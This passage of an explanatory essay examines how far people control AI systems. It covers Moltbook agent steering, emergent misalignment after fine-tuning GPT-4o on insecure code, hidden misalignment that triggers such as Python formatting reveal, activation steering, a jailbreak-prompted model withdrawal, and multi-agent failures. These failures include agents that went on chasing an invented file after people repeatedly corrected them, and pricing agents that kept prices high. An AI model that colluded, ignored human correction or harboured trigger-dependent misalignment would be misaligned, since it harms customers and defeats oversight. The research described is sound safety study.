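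The 15.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many agents were acting on their own. The open database and the false screenshots are stronger evidence against taking the famous posts as spontaneous. They show that people could easily have written the posts and that some did, but the origin of most posts remains unknown.

Li's evidence of steering is stronger where it compares accounts. Four accounts produced 32% of all the comments in the first part of the data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Unconnected agents would be very unlikely to do this on 877 posts. Li suspects a single operator, but the four accounts' comments were more varied than usual, so there may have been several. Zerhoudi and colleagues doubt that there were bot farms, because almost every X account linked to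 Moltbook owned only one agent. However, one person can open many X accounts.

### Norms among the agents

Other researchers thought the agents had formed something like a society. Zerhoudi and colleagues summarise two such studies. Lin and colleagues found that over 150,000 agents had sorted themselves into communities by theme without human direction. Manik and Wang found that about 18% of 39,026 posts urged some action but toxic replies were rare, which they took as a sign that agents were regulating one another. *Agents in the Wild* followed 27,269 agents for nine days and reported that they developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. The manifestos were not typical, since it also found 21 posts friendly to humans for every hostile one.

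The same study calls the interaction "structurally hollow". Agents seldom reciprocated when another agent addressed them. In the larger dataset of Zerhoudi and colleagues, which runs to 9 March, only 3.3% of links between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms, and 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. Communities rarely kept to their subjects. The chess forum, for example, covered other subjects but not chess. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void of bloated bot traffic* describes another study, which looked for lasting changes in agents' behaviour from contact with one another and found the site "socially hollow".

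These findings conflict less than they seem to. An agent can write a creed or a constitution because its model learned from text full of them, and thousands of agents with similar models will produce similar creeds. A site can therefore have the content of a society even though its members have little influence on one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the posting was a thin imitation of human behaviour or a social form unlike the human one. Reciprocity may also be the wrong standard for agents that rarely remember whom they met.

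Some of these studies also assume, without establishing it, that no humans took part. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having "no human users in the interaction loop", but that was a rule that was not always followed. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful, noting that nobody had checked whether all the accounts in its data were non-human and that it had no comparable sample of human posts.

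### The people who wrote the checklist

The clearest evidence of steering concerns Moltbook's own operators. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and found six changes between late January and early March. They compared the agents' behaviour before and after each change, usually for a week on either side.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the instructions | What happened next |
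|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limits on how often agents may comment | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Posts receiving any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Caps on a new agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Such posts fell by 83% |
| 25 February | A puzzle before posts become visible, and looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160% and the spam rate by 87% |
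| About 1 March | New checklist, with an instruction not to post merely because time has passed | Posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints changed behaviour almost overnight, while agents mostly ignored soft guidance. For weeks Moltbook had advised agents to upvote good posts, but few did. After upvoting became an explicit step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Small details also mattered. Every example in the instructions used the forum called "general", and 63% of all posts went there.

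The division between hard and soft is less tidy than this suggests. The rule against cryptocurrency promotion and the advice against needless posting were only sentences in a file, yet a large drop followed each. The comment limit, supposedly hard, had no visible effect. Four days after replies to one's own threads became the top priority, the rate at which authors returned to their threads had not changed. Zerhoudi and colleagues also had no group of agents that kept the old instructions, and traffic on the site was changing fast for other reasons. For example, total posting fell around the time of the cryptocurrency rule, so cryptocurrency's share of the main forum dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

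The first-day caps are the strongest case, because the behaviour they targeted changed suddenly. New agents went from an average of 33 first-day actions to 4. Whoever edited that file could change the behaviour of tens of thousands of agents belonging to different people. This control was imprecise, as the surge of spam after 25 February shows, and Moltbook's operators did not choose what any particular agent wrote. But a visitor who saw only the posts could easily have mistaken their volume and location for the agents' own collective habits. Other features, including the agents' flattering tone and similar descriptions of themselves, stayed the same through all six changes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these features to the underlying models, which the platform did not train.

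### Observations that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of what each agent received before it posted, which would show whether the owner had just sent a message or the program had woken the agent on schedule. An investigator would also have to read the agent's personality file and the platform's checklist, because a scheduled post can carry out an order someone gave weeks earlier. An agent that acts independently may also be following an instruction to do so. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran agents on Moltbook with operating rules that the researchers had written, and one version told the agent to act on its own judgement and "not wait for human input". Posts from agents like these, whose instructions are known, could provide the check that Li's test lacked.

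Without such records, investigators can remove the suspected controller and see whether the pattern survives. Resnick's students took away the radar trap, and the jams remained. On a site like Moltbook, the operators could choose agents at random and block their owners' messages for a week while the heartbeats continued. If those agents preached as often as the others, their owners' messages were not keeping the religion going. The January outage could not show this because it cut off both the owners and the heartbeats for every agent at once.

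Researchers could also run many separate copies of an agent community with neutral instructions and no human messages. If most copies produced a religion, that would show that one can arise without anyone planting it, though someone might still have planted the one on Moltbook. If a religion appeared only when one agent's file mentioned prophets, the author of that file would be its likely source.

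Close coordination between accounts is another sign of steering if it exceeds what a shared schedule or feed would produce. Unsteered systems also return to normal after a disturbance, as the mutation rate in Bedau's simulated world did, so a recovery is not a sign of steering. A pattern that changes when somebody's aims change is more telling. If a thousand agents praise one cryptocurrency until the day its promoter launches another, and then all switch to the new one, the promoter is probably steering them.

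## What a developer controls in a single trained model

Moltbook's operators had not trained the language models behind the agents, which limited what they could change. A single model ought to be easier to control than a site full of agents, because one company made it and usually still runs it.

### What the developer sets

A developer chooses the pre-training data, the training objective (the score that training improves), and the examples and rewards for post-training. Once the model is in use, the developer can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. It also decides who has access and can withdraw the model.

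With these levers a developer can start, stop, limit and steer a model, but cannot specify it in detail. Nobody writes its internal mechanisms, and many of its dispositions (what it tends to do in situations the training didn't cover) also form without anyone choosing them. Anthropic's research post *Persona vectors* (2025) describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science". It cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 took on an alter ego named Sydney, declared love for users and threatened blackmail. More recently, xAI's chatbot Grok for a brief period sometimes identified itself as "MechaHitler".

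### Grown, not built

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base much of their case against building superhuman AI on this gap. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs are grown rather than built, which is a stronger version of Amodei's point.

In its strongest form, the view holds that networks are hard to read and also that training leaves some of their behaviour undetermined. Training adjusts the weights according to the outputs, whatever mechanism produced them. Two networks can therefore answer every training question identically but differ on a question nobody asked. Suppose that every polite reply in the training data also flatters the user. The data fit a disposition to be polite and a disposition to flatter equally well, and the developer will find out which one has formed only when a user is wrong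 about something. The developer can then add examples of polite disagreement, but this training also adjusts the weights according to outputs, and it may leave another gap that nobody has noticed.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that near-total control of a generally intelligent agent would be impossible even in principle. A useful agent has to deal with unforeseen situations, so it needs the autonomy and creativity to work out its own intermediate goals. The same abilities would allow it to deceive or disobey people. If it kept learning, experience could also erode the good behaviour it started with.

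Minai's recommendation is fairly modest, though. Minai would have AI behave in ways that are almost always acceptable to almost everyone affected, which is similar to the standard people apply to each other and to trained animals, none of which they fully control. The argument rules out specifying an agent in detail, but not keeping it within bounds. The point about learning also applies less to a model whose weights stay fixed after training.

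### The insecure code experiment

The best-known evidence that training can produce dispositions nobody chose is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. This effect is now called emergent misalignment.

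Another AI model graded each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the total. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had preregistered. Most answers were still acceptable, and the rate depended heavily on the questions.

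*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two control groups. One group of models was trained on secure code written for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but in its training data the users explicitly requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The insecure code alone was apparently not enough to cause the effect, and it seemed to matter whether the assistant was deceiving the user.

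Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

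Models that had never had safety training also became misaligned, so the bad advice did more than undo that training. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. In this method, a model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each, so it had no wrong answers to copy. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains something close to it.

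### Features that researchers can turn up and down

That "something" turned out to be measurable. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. In the model that Nadaf studied, the list has 5,120 entries for each fragment of text. Researchers often find that a trait corresponds to a particular direction in these numbers, which they can write as another list, *v*, of the same length. To strengthen the trait, they add a multiple of *v* to the activations, *h*, while the model is running:

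*new h = h + a × v*

Steering adds a multiple *a* of a trait's vector *v* to a model's activations *h* and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A negative *a* weakens the trait. In a toy network with only two activations, *h* might be (3, 4) and *v* might be (1, 0). Setting *a* to 2 gives (5, 4), and setting it to −3 gives (0, 4), which removes the trait entirely.

Wang and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features from a list of 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features that had strengthened most after training on bad advice, tested each by steering with it, and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most powerful was especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original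 GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The change in this one feature also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, during pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the villains, because that makes the bad advice more probable. The same characters also affect answers on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested part of this explanation in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found similar features in four models with public weights, and steering with single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they kept finding stories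 about villains and domination.

OpenAI also looked at the features that had weakened most. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes one that is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and the answers stayed coherent.

Anthropic used a simpler method on two small public models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Its researchers took the average activations when a model displayed a trait and subtracted the average when it did not. This gave them a direction for the trait, which they could use to turn malice, flattery or the invention of facts up or down. Suppressing a bad trait after training worked but made the models less capable. Adding the bad trait during training, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine,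 worked better. Because the added activations already accounted for the bad examples, the weights had to change less to fit them. The models kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss on a standard test of knowledge.

Ordinary retraining also reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time using secure code. After 35 steps, which used fewer than 150 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so the new examples had suppressed the broad effect without fully undoing the original training.

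Nobody had chosen this behaviour, and it surprised the researchers who found it. Within months, though, other researchers had a macro-variable they could measure and adjust without tracking billions of weights. This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues meant when they wrote that emergence provides levers for control. It is also another counterexample to step 3, since nobody had needed to foresee the behaviour to control it.

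The researchers had some advantages that a developer may lack, since they already knew which behaviour they were looking for, could provoke it easily and could compare the model with a version from shortly before the change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unknown forms of misbehaviour would be harder to find. They did get some early warning from the toxic persona feature, which strengthened noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the test questions showed no misalignment at that level. The effect was a surprise at first, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning could partly predict its alignment scores afterwards.

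### Repairs that hid the problem

Some of the repairs were less complete than they seemed. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, a common suggestion for preventing emergent misalignment. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the training data, as were 31.2% of GPT-4.1's.

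The trigger could also be unrelated to programming. In another test, the researchers used a set of recipes in which all the fish dishes, and no others, contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Retraining was more reliable. After 10,000 helpful examples, only about 0.4% of the repaired GPT-4o's answers were misaligned with the Python instruction, though this was still several times the rate without it. One of Betley's original controls, training on insecure code for teaching purposes, could also produce hidden misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar educational explanation, but GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

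Inoculation prompting, another repair, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look like what the user wanted. Developers hope the model will then misbehave only when that instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with a dataset of personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, adding an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, most of the models never or almost never gave their name as Hitler, but with it they nearly always did. They also gave that name in a substantial share of answers when instructed *never* to adopt an unexpected character. The results varied greatly between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation worked much better.

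These developers could reduce the misalignment they measured, but they measured it only with questions that did not resemble the bad training data, so they could have missed misalignment that appeared on questions that did. Examining the model's internal features might reveal more of it. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment in models trained on mixtures with as little as 5% insecure code, the same proportion at which Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature strengthen. The two teams used different mixtures, so this match is suggestive at best.

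Steering has also had failures. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model with 70 billion weights that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty reduced that rate only to 20–25%, depending on the method. Honesty may have been the wrong direction to use, since a model can recommend a crime without lying.

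Nadaf had more success by intervening earlier. Before fine-tuning a Qwen model on harmful advice, Nadaf identified a few directions in the model that separated reckless speakers from cautious ones. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the method could not teach that behaviour without the broader misalignment. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, but none removed the disposition.

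Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. One explanation is that the model treats the bad examples as evidence about what kind of author is writing, and uses the same representation of the author for every subject. The other is that training adjusts weights that serve several purposes, so the spread is a by-product. Nadaf's results favour the first explanation, but they come from one model with 14 billion weights. In that model, insecure code for teaching produced at least as many misaligned answers as deceptive insecure code, contrary to Betley's result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates can change substantially when a different judge grades the same answers, and that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The large differences between a model and its control are more reliable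 than the exact percentages.

### Who holds the levers

The experiments on GPT-4o also show how a developer can share some control over its models. Dubiński and colleagues do not work for OpenAI, but they could fine-tune its models because the company sold fine-tuning as a service. They could not adjust the models' internal features because OpenAI kept the weights private. OpenAI's own staff did that work, while outside researchers mostly studied models such as Qwen and Llama, whose developers had published the weights.

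| Lever | Developer keeps the weights | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data and objective | Developer | Developer, before release |
| Further training | Developer, and customers if it offers the service | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
| Standing instructions | Developer and business customers | Whoever runs the copy |
| Internal features | Developer | Whoever runs the copy |
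| Access and withdrawal | Developer, subject to the law | Each holder, for their own copy |

A developer that keeps the weights private comes close to being a single controlling party, at least for the model itself. It can correct a fault once and replace the model for every customer. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this control. It can release a better version, but it cannot make anyone switch, and anyone can fine-tune a copy to make it more harmful or safer. Each copy is as easy to control as before, but nobody can withdraw all of them.

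Governments and companies disagree about whether this loss is acceptable. In July 2026, after talk of US restrictions on Chinese models, Nvidia organised an open letter defending public weights. Masnick (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late and that Anthropic, which had never released a model's weights, did not sign.

### The June withdrawal

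On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, as Bracy explains in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

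The government's reason was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the head of Amazon had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that other models on the market carried the same risks, and that a narrow jailbreak should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

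The shutdown's success would be hard to explain if nobody controlled these models, but it required two parties. The government could order a withdrawal but depended on Anthropic to carry it out and add the safeguards. Anthropic had the technical means but needed permission to restore the models. It could comply only by excluding all users, although the government wanted to exclude just one group. If the weights had been public, the same order would have had little effect on the copies already in circulation.

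Since then the government has taken a larger share of control over access. Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide which organisations could use their most powerful models first. By mid-July the administration was dictating that choice, according to a CNBC report in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Conner (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare in October, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not published its rules. This division of control came from law and politics, and would exist even if engineers understood every weight in the models.

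### The supply-chain ruling

Another dispute concerned how Anthropic might use its control over its own models. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and in February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

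Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts because the government had relied on two separate laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not perform certain national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

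The majority assumes that a developer can change its model's behaviour enough to pose a risk to its customer. It did not have to decide how precise that control is, because a fear can be reasonable on less evidence than proof would require. Developers routinely train models to refuse certain kinds of request, so Anthropic could probably make Claude refuse some military tasks. The insecure code experiments suggest that it would be harder to guarantee that such training changed nothing else.

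## What happens when many AI agents interact

A developer can measure its model's behaviour and, with some effort, change it. But these measurements may not be enough to predict what a thousand agents using that model will do when they trade, vote or pass work to one another. The argument from emergence looks strongest for such groups, because the agents react to one another and may belong to different people.

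### Why testing each agent separately is not enough

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined the risks for companies that run several agents at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

How often a group of agents is wrong depends partly on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check every insurance claim, the company accepts the majority's verdict, and each agent is wrong about 10% of claims. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about only 2.8% of claims (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, plus 0.1³). If the agents share a model and always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong about 10%, so the two extra agents don't reduce errors at all. Testing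 each agent alone would give the same result in both cases.

Real models fall somewhere in between. A follow-up report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., August 2026), cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Agents can also mislead one another. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the follow-up report, describes an example in its summary. Several agents were sharing a file system when one of them invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and been corrupted, and they all stopped their work to try to recover it. They continued even after people repeatedly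 told them that the list had never existed. Testing one agent alone might have caught the original invention, but it would not have shown how the other agents would respond.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole group of agents in a realistic setting. This takes many runs, because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results. The group may also change after the test, as its owner adds agents or connects them differently.

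### One owner or many

The 2025 report covered only systems in which one organisation configures every agent. The 2026 report also covers interactions between agents from different organisations, and its main point is that these interactions change who can fix a problem.

One of its examples is a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The message doesn't give the departure airport, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. The company can prevent this by making the chatbot fill in a form, so that the booking agent has to ask if the airport field is empty.

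Now suppose the booking agent belongs to an airline. The company must now negotiate the form instead of imposing it. Even then, the two sides may read a word such as "authorised" differently. Each has only its own records, and the company cannot reverse a payment without the airline's help.

Organisations can make up for some of this by agreeing on common rules. The operator of an online marketplace, for example, could require standard messages, watch every seller's prices and halt trading if the prices start to move together. Nobody can do this across the open internet. A company there can restrict its own agent, or deal only with agents that meet some voluntary standard, though much of the infrastructure for checking whether they meet it does not exist yet. Moltbook had features of both settings, since its agents had thousands of owners but one operator wrote their checklist.

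A company can also cross this boundary without noticing. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company becomes part of a system it only partly controls.

Interactions between AI agents were still uncommon when Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in mid-2026. Companies often had several agents but seldom connected them deliberately, except in programming tools that start helper agents. Most agents that dealt with the public had narrow tasks. Evidence about larger groups therefore comes mainly from experiments.

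### Conventions without a leader

Human groups often settle on a word or a greeting that nobody chose for them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of language models would do the same. They made groups of 24 agents, all using the same model, and repeatedly picked two at random to play a naming game. Each player chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not.

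Each agent could see what had happened in its last five games. Its instructions did not mention a larger group, and it received no reward for agreement across the group. Even so, groups using each of the four models settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the models and longer with Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The process is easiest to follow in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents using the model Llama 3.1 nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. A letter that was slightly ahead by luck therefore produced more matches, which put it further ahead.

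Some letters won more often than others, so luck was only part of the explanation. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but 56.3% of the time by their third. The difference came from how agents responded to particular histories. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, and failed both times, chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. The two rates would have been equal if the letters were interchangeable.

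Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appeared in groups whose members seemed unbiased at the start. A simple test can miss such a bias, but testing individual agents could still reveal its source. The researchers found it by giving single agents invented histories and recording their choices. They needed to know which histories to try, and then to work out how the choices would add up.

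### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other letter. With enough of these committed agents, the rest of the group switched. In one case with Llama 3, 2% was enough, or a single agent in a group of 48, while Llama 2 groups could require 67%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

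One person may therefore still be able to change a convention that formed without a leader. In the right Llama 3 group, they could change what all the other agents did by inserting one stubborn agent. In the most resistant Llama 2 group, they would have needed to supply most of the agents.

The sociologists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg suggested that the models may have agreed simply because they recognised the game and reproduced its usual ending, since papers about naming games are probably in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that repeating a letter after a match made the result trivial.

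*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that repeating a successful letter works well for two players who keep meeting. In a larger group, different pairs would settle on different letters, and if they all refused to change, the group would never agree. When the original researchers asked the models about the game, every model described a single opponent. The agents also could not have learned from papers about naming games whether to settle on Q or M.

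This convincingly answers the claim that the agents were reciting a known result. Their habit of copying a successful choice may still come from training, but that is compatible with weak emergence. The agents also formed their convention within limits set by the researchers, who chose the scores, the length of the memory and the available letters.

### Larger groups can be easier to predict

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), groups of LLM agents usually became more predictable as they grew.

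The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. Some of the word pairs were socially loaded. When copies of GPT-4o had to agree on either "White" or "African", small groups settled on "African" 62.6% of the time. As the groups grew, this rose to 72.0%, then 98.1%, then 100%. For other models and word pairs, the group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

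For very large groups, they could replace the simulation with a formula. Let *x_k* be the fraction of agents with history *k*, and let *P_k(i, j)* be the chance that an agent with history *i* ends up with history *k* after meeting one with history *j*. Then

*rate of change of x_k = (sum over all i and j of x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j)) − x_k*

The product *x_i × x_j* is the chance that a random meeting involves those two histories. The sum therefore counts agents arriving at history *k*, and the final term counts agents leaving it. The fractions *x_i* are the group's macro-variables. Chance can decide the result among 24 agents, but its effects cancel out in a large enough group. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also found that random drift weakens in larger groups.

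Groups could still settle on a different word from the one their first moves suggested. On their first move, copies of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". Four models had almost the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups using two of them settled on "her" and groups using the other two on "his". Running the simulation would have predicted these results much better than looking only at the first moves.

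These groups were unusually simple, since the agents were all copies of each other and met at random. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites another experiment in which agents agreed on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size. Large Llama groups in the study by Flint and colleagues also sometimes failed to agree on "old" or "young". Size alone therefore does not determine whether a group is predictable, contrary to the claim in step 2 of the argument that size makes a group unpredictable.

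### Sellers that keep prices high

Letters are harmless, but prices are not. Economists have worried for years that sellers' pricing programs might learn to keep prices high without any human agreement to do so. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), uses a simulated market that shows why this could happen. Two companies sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If one charges *p* and the other *r*, the first sells

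*100 × A / (A + B + 1), where A = e^((2 − p)/0.25) and B = e^((2 − r)/0.25)*

The 1 in the formula stands for customers who buy from neither. The table gives the profits that follow from it.

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

At 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, so economists treat this as the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both sellers would charge 1.92. If both charge 1.92, either can gain 7.3 for one round by cutting its price to 1.66. But if the other responds and both fall back to 1.47, each earns 11.5 less per round than at 1.92. The cut is therefore unprofitable if it leads to even one such round.

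In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues put programs into a market of this kind. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run profit from each price and revises the estimate after every round. Nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one program undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price for several rounds and then gradually raised it again.

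The result had limited practical importance, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can exploit it. Language models don't need this training because they come already trained. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, and repeated this 21 times for each of two sets of instructions. The agents could see the prices from the last 100 rounds and keep notes. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention that the competitor was also a computer program.

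Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets of instructions, but small differences in wording affected how high they went. Agents told not to undermine profitability set higher prices than agents told that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The first group's profits came close to those of a monopoly. The researchers report that their main findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

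To find out why, the researchers restarted runs from an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, which is good evidence that such notes affect prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars, so it is unclear how much of the increase such notes caused.

### How the set-up affects prices

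The most recent work suggests that high prices are not inevitable. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first tried seven conventional learning programs in every possible pairing. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled close to the competitive price. Q-learning was not among the seven, but the researchers note that its results depend heavily on its settings and on whether the sellers use the same program.

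Two language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full record of both sellers' prices and each chose one price per round. In another set-up, two agents competed prices down almost to cost. They received a summary of results instead of the full record, and every 25 rounds they set the probabilities with which a program would choose among possible prices. When the researchers combined different set-ups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still charged more than cost.

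The two main set-ups differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show which difference matters most. In practice, somebody has to choose the set-up. A company decides what information its agent receives and how often it acts, and a marketplace may decide whether sellers can see one another's prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an inspector who examined only the model and its instructions would miss much of what determines the price. High prices can therefore emerge without anyone asking for them and still depend on decisions that people could change.

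### Alliances and deference

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for 15 kinds of group failure, including collusion. In their pricing experiment, three agents sold the same product for ten rounds and could send one another public messages. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed high.

| Instructions | Collusive runs |
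|---|---|
| Maximise total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, with advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, with a patient, reward-seeking personality | 3 of 5 |

The researchers suspect that the personality encouraged collusion. This is plausible but not yet well supported, because even if the last two sets of instructions were equally likely to produce collusion, all three collusive runs would fall under the same set about one time in six.

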